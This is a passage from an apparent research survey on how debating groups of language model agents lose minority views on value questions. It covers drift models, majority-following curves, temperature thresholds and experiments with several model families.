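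Other researchers have looked for ways to make the expected belief in the right answer rise. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside an earlier proof, by Hu and colleagues, that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents attach confidence scores to their answers, and belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence is correlated with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar effect by training agents so that their private critique of the debate favors the right answer. A value question gives these methods no right answer to favor. If a model is more confident in the answer it already leans toward, the same mathematics implies that the group would move toward that answer.

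### How a constant average can lose a view

An opinion can disappear from a group even if its expected share stays the same, just as a gambler in a fair game can go broke even though their expected wealth stays the same. The simplest example is a group of five agents that copy one another. In every round, each agent replaces its answer with the one that a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself, gave in the previous round.

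If one agent starts out favoring the young adult, the expected number of supporters stays at one in every round. But once a view loses all its supporters, no one can copy it, so every run ends in unanimity. The final share of supporters is therefore either 0 or 1. Its expected value is still 0.2, so the minority view takes over with probability 0.2 and vanishes with probability 0.8.

The view is gone after one round in 33 percent of runs, after two rounds in 48 percent and after three in 57 percent. Another way to track the loss is to measure diversity, the chance that two random picks from the group disagree (the same agent may be picked twice). Diversity starts at 0.32, and each round multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of agents. With five agents the factor is 0.8, so expected diversity halves in about three rounds, compared with about 34 rounds for 50 agents.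 Population geneticists use the same calculation for genetic drift, in which genes spread or die out by chance.

Across many runs, the young adult would get the bed one time in five, so the system would pass a test of distributional pluralism even though every run ends in unanimity.

The copying model is harsher on minority answers than the model Choi and colleagues use, because its agents forget. Agents in Choi and colleagues' model keep all their old points, so five new answers affect an agent with five points far more than one with a hundred. If five identical agents in that model each start with one point for the young adult and four for the parent, the expected chance that two of their answers differ starts at 0.32, as in the copying model, but never falls below 0.28, however long they talk. Early luck shifts the group's belief somewhat, and the belief then settles between the extremes.

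The average stays constant in both models, but one has near-total loss and the other almost none. The outcomes differ because agents in the two models carry different amounts of their earlier belief into the next round. Language model agents probably fall in between, given the evidence that they hold on to their latest opinion but give little weight to their first.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) analyzes an intermediate case. Each agent holds a probability for each answer. A speaker sends one answer drawn from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way toward that answer. If speakers sent their full probabilities, the rule would reduce to DeGroot averaging, and a group without a preference would never develop one. Sending a single sampled answer lets such a group develop a preference, because one agent's arbitrary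 choice becomes evidence for the next. With α = 1 the listener copies the answer it receives, and Tanaka shows that an answer's chance of winning equals its starting share. For smaller α there is no proof that groups reach full agreement, but one answer still tends to win in simulations.

Adding agents makes a minority answer less likely to lose by chance but more likely to lose to an answer the model slightly favors. With two answers and an even start, Tanaka's approximation gives the favored answer a winning probability of 1/(1 + exp(−Nb/α)), where b is the strength of the model's leaning. A b of 0.05 raises the chance that an undecided speaker names the favored answer from 50 to about 51 percent. With that b and an α of 0.5, the favored answer wins 69 percent of the time in a group of 8 and more than 99 percent of the time in a group of 50.

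Tanaka found this pattern in groups of GPT-4o agents that had to settle on a name for an object. Either "Dog" or "Cat" could win in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted more slowly in larger groups, at close to the predicted rates. These experiments show that chance can produce consensus among language models, but the labels were meaningless and no agent had a reason to keep one. An agent committed to a value might drift much less.

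### A pull toward the majority

An agent that copies a randomly chosen agent adopts the view of an 80 percent majority 80 percent of the time. An agent that follows the majority adopts that view more often. This can help on questions with right answers. When Choi and colleagues had each agent adopt the previous round's majority answer with a probability of 30 percent, Qwen2.5's average accuracy rose from 73 to 76 percent after two rounds. In the hospital group, the same rule would give the dissenter a 30 percent chance in every round of having its view replaced by the majority's, whatever its reasons.

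Language models follow majorities without any such rule. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly. They describe the state of a group by its margin m, the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to 1, when everyone supports A. The probability that an agent picks A is

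P(m) = ½(tanh[β(m + h)] + 1).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β = 0, the agent ignores the group and answers at random. The number h is the model's leaning, positive if it favors A. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so a leaning of 0.2 toward A exactly offsets a group that is split 60 to 40 in favor of B.

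In the hospital group, let A be the young adult, so m = −0.6. With β = 2 and no leaning, an agent picks the young adult 8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if it copied at random.

The agent responds to the split it sees, which may differ from the true one. If a summary tells every agent only that the group favored the parent, they in effect see m = −1, and the probability falls to 2 percent. An omission in a single summary can therefore make the next round much more damaging than the actual split would.

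The next table shows the percentage of agents that hold the minority view over several rounds, starting at 20 percent with β = 2. It assumes that all agents update once per round and that the group is large enough for chance to average out.

| Round | No leaning (h = 0) | Weak leaning toward the minority view (h = 0.1) | Strong leaning toward the minority view (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
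| 1 | 8 | 12 | 31 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 52 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 85 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 99 |

With no leaning toward the minority view, or only a weak one, the minority shrinks to a few percent. The remaining minority answers are random slips by agents that mostly side with the majority, rather than the views of a lasting group of dissenters. With a strong leaning, the minority view takes over almost completely.

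### Where the leaning overpowers the majority

A boundary separates these two outcomes, and one can derive it from the curve. After all agents have updated, the expected margin is 2P(m) − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stays where it is if this equals the current margin:

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve meets the diagonal line. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line, so they meet only once, on the side the leaning favors. If β is greater than 1 and h is small, they meet three times. Two of these points are stable, one near unanimity for A and the other near unanimity for B. The third is a tipping point between them, from which the group moves toward one or the other.

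As the leaning toward A grows, the curve shifts until the stable point on B's side and the tipping point merge. At that moment the curve just touches the line, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − m²), which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Substituting this into the equation above yields the largest leaning that a majority for B can withstand:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

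where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A stronger pull toward the majority raises the limit. It is about 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3.

When the leaning is weaker than h_c, a starting majority can persist against it. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the tipping point is about 40 percent, so a minority view that starts below that level loses even though the model leans toward it. When the leaning is stronger than h_c, the favored view wins whatever the starting split. With h = 0.4, a view that starts with 5 percent support reaches 98 percent after six rounds.

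Neither side of the boundary protects minorities as such. They lose to the majority on one side, while on the other they win if their values happen to match the model's and otherwise lose faster than they would have to the majority alone.

Chance makes the boundary less sharp in small groups. Suppose a group with β = 2 and h = 0.1 has settled against the leaning, so that each agent has a 3.5 percent chance of giving the other answer. In a group of five, two agents do so in the same round about 1 percent of the time, which brings the group to its tipping point. In a group of 50, about 20 would have to do so at once, which practically never happens.

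### The test on nine models

De Marzo and colleagues measured the curve for nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political or social, such as "rehabilitative justice" and "punitive justice", and a few were trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". Each prompt listed the other agents under random names with the opinion each supported, and asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support. The tanh curve was a good fit for almost all combinations of model and opinion pair.

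They then ran groups of 50 agents, updating one randomly chosen agent at a time. With Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups always moved to self-identification. When 70 percent of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups ended there and others moved to self-identification. When 90 percent did, virtually all groups stayed with biological sex classification. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model ended at renewable energy from every starting split. Llama 3.1 8B ended at self-identification from every starting split, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the topic.

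For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary, where a majority could persist against the leaning. The share was about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues give no percentages for the other six models, but smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had fewer pairs inside the boundary because they followed the majority less strongly. In three model families, the larger of two models had the higher β on most pairs, but the difference was large in only one family.

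The boundary also predicted what groups did. For each model, the researchers took 20 random pairs and started ten groups per pair with 95 percent of the agents against the leaning. Groups inside the boundary mostly stayed there, and groups outside it mostly returned to the leaning.

In another test, they added agents that never changed their answer and later removed them. After the removal, a group could stay on the side these agents had pushed it to if the pair was inside the boundary, but it went back if the pair was outside. The agents in these groups have no memory, so the stubborn agents' influence can last only through the tally they leave behind. A temporary imbalance can therefore do lasting damage to a minority value, because agents that arrive later see a large majority and join it, even though the agents that created it have gone.

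De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles against the model's leaning, but that label is questionable for many of these topics. If 45 of 50 agents speak for people who prefer punitive justice, a group that stays with punitive justice represents those people better than one that drifts to the model's preference. Developers may have given the model some leanings deliberately, such as a refusal to endorse cruelty, and losing those would be a failure. But there is no special reason to think the model's leaning on gun control or mandatory voting is right.

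The curve kept its shape under five wordings of the prompt, but β and h changed enough that a pair could fall inside the boundary with one wording and outside it with another. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly and the leaning tended to weaken, so majorities in larger groups may be somewhat harder to dislodge.

### Noise and mixed groups

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses almost the same equation but focuses on randomness. Users can set a language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. In Okawa's theory, a group settles on a shared answer once λρN/T exceeds roughly 1, where λ is the agents' conformity, ρ the share of the other agents that each one reads, N the number of agents and T the temperature. Below that threshold, random variation keeps breaking up the majority, but above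 it even a slight leaning can grow into near-unanimity.

In very large groups the change would be abrupt. Most debates involve only three to ten agents, and the theory predicts a gradual change in groups that small, because chance differences between runs are large compared with the pull of the group. Okawa found a gradual change in groups choosing between two neutral symbols and in groups deciding whether Jane or John should get a task such as coordinating security or arranging the catering.

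Temperature had a similar effect in two more realistic tasks. In one, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000, then read the others' proposals and revised their own over seven rounds. At low temperatures, the portfolios quickly converged on American assets. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot replies was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. At low temperatures, the groups came to favor replies by their own model, usually within one or two rounds, and agreed less often with human raters. Both biases were weaker at higher temperatures. Neither task began with a defined minority, so the results show how a bias grows within a group. In the investment task, that bias would work against an agent that first proposed a more international portfolio.

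Low temperature, however, makes agents respond more predictably to the group and also makes them more likely to give their own preferred answers. In Okawa's equation with conformity set to zero, a leaning of 0.1 leads 55 percent of agents to the favored answer at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at a temperature of 0.1. Much of the agreement at low temperature could therefore arise without agents influencing each other. The increase in agreement after the first round is better evidence of influence, although agents can also change their answers simply because they are asked again. Asking each agent repeatedly on its own would help to separate these two causes.

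Okawa's estimates of conformity in the Jane and John debates indicate that this worry applies to some real models. Conformity was strongest for DeepSeek V3 and positive for Llama models, but negative for the GPT models, which suggests that they tended to move away from the group. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still became nearly unanimous on this task at low temperatures, and their shared leaning seems a more likely cause than conformity.

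Two measurements by De Marzo and colleagues also fit poorly with Okawa's threshold. If the pull of the majority were proportional to 1/T, it would fall to a fifth when the temperature T rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but they found only minor changes. If it grew in proportion to the number of agents, a group of 500 would have 25 times the pull of a group of 20, but β hardly changed. The two studies mostly used different models and prompts. Even so, the threshold is probably better for predicting which direction a change will push a group than for calculating when the group will lock in.

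Mixing different models weakened the consensus. Okawa compared groups of three agents that all used the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) with groups that had one agent of each. An adjustable artificial bias pushed the agents toward one answer or the other. The final margin ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. According to the theory, each model has an S-shaped curve with its own midpoint, and the average of several such curves is less steep than any one of them, so a mixed group can settle at partial agreement.

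A mixed group of models might therefore keep a minority view that a uniform group would lose. But the surviving disagreement may reflect the models' different leanings rather than any disagreement among the people they are supposed to represent.

### What a tally leaves out

These models reduce a discussion to a count of answers, so they leave out argument, which is how a minority would normally hope to win. An agent in these models that sees four votes for the parent and one for the young adult responds the same way whether the dissenter has an excellent argument or none. The agents in De Marzo's groups had no arguments to read. The agents in Choi's debates did read one another's full responses, but the theory counts only their final answers.

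Sharing reasons could help a minority by persuading others, or hurt it because the majority would offer four arguments and the minority only one. Yang earlier found that some models move toward the majority when shown a tally but barely respond to a group's written arguments, so β measured from a tally may not apply to debates.

The prompt in De Marzo's study also listed what every other agent supported but not the agent's own previous answer. A dissenting answer therefore appeared only in the other agents' prompts. When the dissenter's turn came, a fresh copy of the model read a nearly unanimous list and had no record of having disagreed. The results may overstate how easily a dissenter gives way in a system that shows agents their earlier statements.

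A forced choice between two labels also excludes any view that fits neither, even before the first round begins. Somebody who wants the hospital to draw lots for the bed, for example, can't say so.

Okawa extends the equations to more than two options, which helps if the options can be listed in advance, but written positions are harder to model. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the martingale result requires a fixed set of answers and agents that update by counting them, and that open-ended writing has neither. A written position on the hospital bed can include part of the dissenter's view, for example by giving the parent priority only when the patients' chances of survival are equal. Counting answers would not distinguish that compromise from a complete defeat for the dissenter.

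## Experiments with AI groups on questions without a right answer

Researchers study how agents dispute questions of values in writing by assigning them opposing positions, letting them read one another's reasons for several rounds, and tracking how much disagreement remains. The test by Fadel and colleagues is the most direct so far because they compared every group with the same agents working alone.

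### The same agents alone and together

Fadel and colleagues set up groups of 25 agents with roles such as nurse, factory worker and retiree. Each group discussed one of four questions: whether to protect or restrict abortion, whether to put the environment or economic growth first, whether to raise or lower immigration, and whether politics should move left or right. Twelve agents started on each side, split equally among strong, moderate and mild supporters, and one started neutral.

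In the first round, each agent defended its assigned position. In each of the other nine, it read two or three sentences of its own previous reasoning and the same amount from each neighbor, then stated its current position. The agents did not see one another's stance labels or confidence ratings, so they could influence one another only through their arguments.

The researchers tried three networks. In one, every agent read all 24 others. In another, the agents were arranged in a ring and each read about six others, mostly nearby. In the last, the agents were split into two halves with few links between them, and each read six or seven others. Each run used one of three small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral or Qwen2.5) for all the agents, and there were 108 group runs and 36 solo runs. Another model, Gemma 2, rated each text on a seven-step scale from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly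 for).

| Condition | Stance variance in round 1 | Stance variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Ring | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two halves | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of the 108 group runs, the variance ended lower than it did when the same agents ran alone. Averaged over the three networks, the variance in the group runs fell from 0.573 to 0.113, but slightly more than half of that fall also occurred in the solo runs.

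Almost all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds, and the variance then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 for eight more rounds. Part of the early drop may come from the prompts, since only the round 1 prompt instructed agents to match the strength of their wording to their position. An agent that strongly supported a side, for example, had to argue forcefully and concede nothing.

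In groups, too, 62 to 69 percent of the total fall in variance had occurred by round 2, when agents first read one another. Later rounds kept reducing the remaining disagreement in groups, whereas solo agents lost almost no more variance with further repetition.

The networks differed less than they appear to in the table. Only the difference between the ring and the full network was statistically clear, and it was no longer clear when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' declared stances instead of Gemma's readings. The ring also had far fewer links, so its lower loss could be due to how many other agents each agent read rather than the pattern of connections.

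### Two equal sides, one survivor

Averaging can't explain where these groups ended. The assigned positions had a mean of zero, so agents that averaged them would have drifted toward neutral. In 21 runs, all 25 agents ended with the same extreme stance, either strongly for or strongly against. In another 32 runs, one of the two sides had no agents left, though the agents' stances still varied in strength. Across all group runs, the agents became more extreme, with their average distance from neutral rising from 0.70 to 0.78. In the solo runs, it fell to 0.60.

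The groups started evenly split, so none of them had an initial minority to lose. The experiment shows that a view held by half of a group can disappear within ten rounds. It is less informative about a group that starts with 20 agents on one side and five on the other. A majority that large might win more reliably, or the model's leaning might favor the five.

Stable opposition was rare. At least seven agents with moderate or strong views remained on each side in only two of the 108 runs. But Fadel and colleagues fixed which agents each one read, without regard to opinion. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents choose their own contacts and can split into opposing camps. Agents that mostly read like-minded neighbors may hold a minority view for longer.

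When a group starts evenly split, chance probably helps decide which side prevails. When Fadel and colleagues repeated a discussion with the same model, topic and type of network but different random seeds, the three runs ended with a similar degree of agreement in only 8 of 36 cases. The other obvious possible influence is the model's leaning, but they did not compare the agents' drift with the model's position.

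*The Deliberative Illusion* compares the majority stance at the end of each discussion with the answer the agents' underlying model gives when asked about the issue directly. The two matched in roughly 65 to 76 percent of cases. This suggests that the model's own leaning strongly influences the outcome, although a match could also occur if most agents held the model's preferred view from the beginning.

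Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, separated the two influences by studying conversations between just two agents. The topics ranged from abortion and the distribution of wealth to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with one of five opinions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the researchers measured its opinion again after each of five exchanges. They then fitted an equation to the changes. Without its smaller terms, it reads

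Δx₁ = α(x₂ − x₁) + β(b − x₁).

Here x₁ is the agent's opinion, x₂ is its partner's, and b is the opinion the model tends toward on this topic. α measures how strongly the partner pulls on the agent, β measures how strongly the agent is pulled toward b, and both pulls fade as the conversation goes on. If two agents start at −2 and 2 and b is 1.5, their pulls on each other cancel out on average, so only the pull toward b can move the pair's average away from zero.

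Brockers and colleagues tested six models, and in all of them the model's leaning explained more of the variation than any other single factor. The partner's influence came second for most models. For GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the partner's effect tended to be larger than the leaning's, but these models also changed their opinions least, so this partly reflects how weak their leanings were. Opinions in Grok's pairs ended about as far apart as they started. In the other models, opinions moved closer together, usually within the first exchange or two, which fits the early losses in Fadel's groups.

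### Diversity missing before the first exchange

A group may also have few minority values to lose, because a model can give similar answers in every role it plays. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about topics such as religion, family, politics and trust. Five agents answered 223 of its questions as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand.

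Xu and colleagues define the distance between two agents as

d(x, y) = 100 × √(Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / ΣΔₖ²),

where xₖ and yₖ are the agents' answers to question k and Δₖ is the largest difference that the question allows. On a single question with four possible answers, agents that choose 1 and 3 are two of three possible steps apart, a distance of 67. The diversity of a group is the average distance over all its pairs. It is 0 if everyone answers identically.

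For comparison, the researchers calculated the same score from each country's most common answers and got 44.07. None of the 18 models reached it, and their average was about 29. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.12, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.44, GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, and Qwen2.5-32B was lowest with 20.44. Even these scores may be too high, since random variation in an agent's answers accounted for scores of 7 to 15 in a separate check.

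The human score also leaves out minorities, because it uses only each country's most common answer. A Brazilian who disagrees with most Brazilians has no effect on it. The missing diversity is therefore variation between national majorities, and a system could match the human score without representing anyone who disagrees with the majority in their country.

Across the 18 models, the diversity of the agents had almost no correlation with how closely they matched the answers of the countries they represented (−0.12). Grok 3's agents, for example, matched their countries fairly well but were similar to one another. If every agent errs slightly toward a common middle, each error can look minor even though together they remove much of the difference between the agents.

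Xu and colleagues then let agents from six model families see the others' previous answers to a question before answering it again. After one round, diversity fell in every group, by an average of 1.27 points. Over five rounds, some groups, including Claude Opus 4.7's, stayed at their new level while many others kept losing diversity, and none returned to its starting level. Most of the missing diversity in this experiment was missing before the agents saw one another's answers. The average shortfall at that point was about 15 points, roughly twelve times the loss from the first exchange.

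Fadel and colleagues found a far larger effect of interaction than Xu's team did, and little of the difference comes from how the two teams measured spread. Fadel's team used variance, which squares distances and so makes losses look larger than they do on Xu's measure. When converted to a distance, the average loss in Fadel's groups is still about 56 percent, compared with roughly 4 percent in Xu's first round.

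The agents' starting points probably matter more. Fadel and colleagues assigned positions across the whole scale, including many the model would not have chosen, so their agents started with plenty of disagreement. Xu's agents started with answers the model produced for each nationality, which were already close together. They also saw other agents' survey answers, whereas Fadel's agents read up to 24 written arguments. Newer and larger models may have been steadier too. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so how much each one contributes is unclear. Xu and colleagues also had no comparison group of agents answering alone, so some of the small loss they found might have occurred just from asking the agents again.

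Using several models in one group helped only a little. Xu and colleagues worked through all 1.89 million ways of assigning their 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination beat the best single model by 1.65 points but remained more than six points below the human score. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes a larger benefit in policy debates among small models, where giving each value perspective its own model significantly reduced artificial agreement. However, agents with minority perspectives still tended to adopt the majority's arguments.

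Low diversity may also narrow a group's choices. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 agents voted on which four to fund out of 13 public projects, such as education, security or migration services. The least diverse group of five nationalities gave most of its votes to a few projects, while the most diverse group spread its votes widely. But the two groups represented different countries, whose priorities may explain the contrast just as well as diversity does.

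### Who answers first

In the discussions above, agents answered at the same time. If they take turns, the first to speak can shape every later answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, compared the two arrangements using 1,000 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask strangers who was at fault in a dispute. They picked the cases on which the forum's users disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each case, with instructions to seek the right verdict and not to change their own just to reach agreement.

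When two models answered at the same time, they often agreed immediately, which ended the debate. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

| Pair | Cases with initial disagreement | Cases in which each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 34% | Claude 28%, GPT 3% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47% | Claude 34%, Gemini 33% |
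| GPT and Gemini | 46% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all 1,000 cases. When the models disagreed with GPT, Claude changed its verdict in more than four fifths of cases and Gemini in almost nine tenths, while GPT rarely changed its own. Two debaters who disagree have no majority to follow, so these results show that one model's judgment can dominate without a majority behind it.

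GPT behaved very differently when the models took turns. If Claude went first, GPT agreed with it in the first round in nearly 90 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent when they answered at the same time. If GPT went first, Claude agreed with it in only 40 percent, so Claude seems to have moved away from a verdict it had just read. When Gemini went second, it agreed with either of the others in about 90 percent of cases.

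Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates to separate an agent's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow others. For GPT, having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied the odds of giving it again by 8.3. Each other model that had already given a verdict in the current round multiplied the odds that GPT would give the same one by 8.7. The corresponding factors were 4.5 and 1.05 for Claude, and 2.8 and 5.2 for Gemini. GPT apparently follows others before it has answered and sticks to its answer afterward, so whether it would keep a minority view depends heavily on whether it has stated that view before seeing the majority's.

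When the researchers told the models to give agreement more weight, GPT changed its verdict five times as often when paired with Claude and 18 times as often when paired with Gemini. Its apparent resistance to changing its verdict was therefore partly due to the original instructions, which gave priority to reaching the right verdict.

The debates also changed which values the models cited. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT more often cited personal autonomy, boundaries and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini more often cited empathy and constructive dialogue. After changing a verdict, Claude and Gemini often cited GPT's values of personal liberty for the first time. GPT rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often added empathy and understanding.

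In debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60 percent, compared with 6 to 17 percent in debates that stayed unresolved. Some values may be more persuasive than others. The change in values could also follow the change in verdict instead of causing it, because a model that has switched its verdict needs a new justification, and its opponent has just supplied one.

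The order in which agents answer can matter even if none of them revises its answer. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents rate a film from 1 to 10, one after another. In some runs, each agent saw the average of all earlier ratings, and in some, each had its own detailed persona.

When agents had personas but didn't see the average, their ratings stayed varied. When they had personas and saw the average, a slight early lead for one side tended to grow. For one film, ratings were mixed at first, but after one side pulled slightly ahead, the other nearly disappeared. Agents that saw the average but had no personas mostly repeated the first opinion, whether positive or negative. Without personas or the average, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral rated films positively almost every time.

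Each agent in this experiment spoke only once, so none gave up a view. The minority shrank because later agents, who had read a summary of earlier opinions, were less likely to express the minority view. A different speaking order could have produced a different majority among the same 100 personas.

### Minorities that move the group

In some experiments a minority wins over most of the group. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) tested groups of 50 agents, up to ten of which never changed their stance. These fixed agents strongly agreed with a policy, which was scored as 2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The others started between −1 and 1 and could move by at most one step per round. For ten rounds, every agent read all the others' stances and justifications. Llama 3.2 played all the agents.

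The table shows how far the other agents moved toward the fixed agents' position.

| Policy | No fixed agents | Two fixed agents | Ten fixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration rules | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Strong climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |

Since the others started near zero on average, a shift of 1.9 means that almost all of them ended up strongly agreeing. This happened on three topics when a fifth of the group was fixed, but the model was already drifting toward the same side on those topics without any fixed agents. Two fixed agents added about 0.2 to 0.4 on three topics and nothing on climate. Berjawi and colleagues never placed fixed agents at the opposite extreme, so the experiment cannot show how well a minority does when the model leans against it.

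The researchers considered the shifts surprisingly large because the Friedkin–Johnsen formula predicted a shift of only 0.47 with ten fixed agents. But they had set the weight on first opinions at 50 percent, far above most measured values for language model agents. With a weight of 5 percent, the same formula gives a shift of about 1.5 after ten rounds, as large as the shift on AI regulation. The minority may have needed no special persuasive power, because agents that give little weight to their first opinions move toward agents that never change theirs.

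This makes it harder to explain why fixed agents mainly prevented agreement in Dhayalkar's simulations. One difference is that those simulations relied on responses to a single peer's probability, while Berjawi's agents read the whole group's arguments and judged policies that the model often leaned for or against.

The two studies also leave open whether a minority's influence grows steadily or jumps once it reaches a certain size. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, where a program updates the agents' beliefs by a form of averaging, the majority shifted gradually as the share of committed agents rose from 5 to 40 percent. But the majority-following curve of De Marzo and colleagues predicts a tipping point beyond which the whole group switches.

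In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) did observe such switches, though not in a dispute about values. Randomly paired agents each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if their choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few encounters, and its prompt did not mention a larger group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, in most models within about 15 rounds.

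The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two letters and added agents that always chose the other one. The whole group switched once there were enough of these agents, and stayed mixed when there were fewer. The share needed ranged from 2 percent in Llama 3 70B, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent in Llama 2 70B, which is no longer a minority. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 percent.

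Much of this range depended on which letter the group had already adopted. Groups tended to settle on some letters, called "strong", and a much smaller minority could overturn a weak letter than a strong one. In Llama 3.1's groups, the weak letter was so unstable that the group abandoned it even without any committed agents.

Agents showed no clear preference before they had played. In one test, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8 percent of the time in its first encounter and 56 percent by its third. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulate as agents react to one another. Most measurements of a model's leaning rely on its opinion in isolation, so they may miss a preference that appears only in a group.

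These successful minorities had several advantages that an ordinary dissenter lacks:

- They never updated. An ordinary dissenter reconsiders its answer in every round, while a fixed agent keeps its answer by design.
- Their opponents had little reason to resist. Berjawi's other agents started with mild or neutral views, and agents in the letter game lost points whenever they failed to match a committed partner. In the hospital bed example, the agents that favor the parent gain nothing by matching the dissenter.
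- In the letter game, agents met one at a time. An agent could not see that 90 percent of the group still agreed with it, and after a few encounters with committed agents, its short memory might contain little else.

A minority can also benefit when the model already leans toward its view, and sometimes this may decide the outcome. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes groups of 100 agents in which ten began with a positive opinion. When contact between the two sides was at its highest, Llama's agents shifted until "agree" was the most common position. The study used the same setup with Gemma's agents and concludes that the choice of model determines whether such a shift happens. The success of a minority could therefore depend on the model, even if its arguments and numbers stay the same.

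Some models may be easy to sway. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them on questions about green energy and other topics. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 percent disagreed, but GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority disagreed. This may not help dissenters, because an agent that gives way to a minority will presumably give way to a majority too. GPT-4o-mini agents in the minority would then be at least as easy to sway as those in the majority.

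Agents that already endorsed a core value, such as promoting green energy, resisted pressure to drop it, while agents that had rejected the value adopted it easily. A tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern. In either case, a minority that endorses a value could be much more likely to keep its view than an equally large minority that rejects it.

### Assigned views and automatic readings

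In most of these experiments, a dissenter's view came from its prompt. Fadel, for example, gave each agent an "initial belief" and told it that it could keep or change that belief. A model may lose such a view more easily than one it acquired in training. Brockers and colleagues found that, even before the conversation began, some agents had not adopted the extreme opinion assigned to them, for instance on whether Bach was a greater composer than Stravinsky.

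They also gave agents opinions in a stronger way, by training five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change. Each version was trained on 725 messages expressing a different level of agreement that the issue is important. The version trained on strong disagreement kept tending toward disagreement in conversation, which no model without this training did when assigned the same opinion. Agents trained to represent a particular community might therefore hold on to minority values better than the prompted agents in Fadel's groups. However, 13 of Fadel's 25 agents were explicitly instructed to favor information that supported their beliefs, and the groups still collapsed.

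Automatic scoring adds some uncertainty. One of Fadel's co-authors labeled 1,473 of the agents' texts by hand. Gemma's label matched the hand label in 62 percent of cases and was at most one step away in 93 percent. When it was wrong, it mostly rated the text as more extreme than it was. These errors probably don't explain the main result, because the agents' self-declared stances also had lower variance than the solo reference in 98 of 108 runs, and a tendency toward extreme labels would have affected solo and group runs alike.

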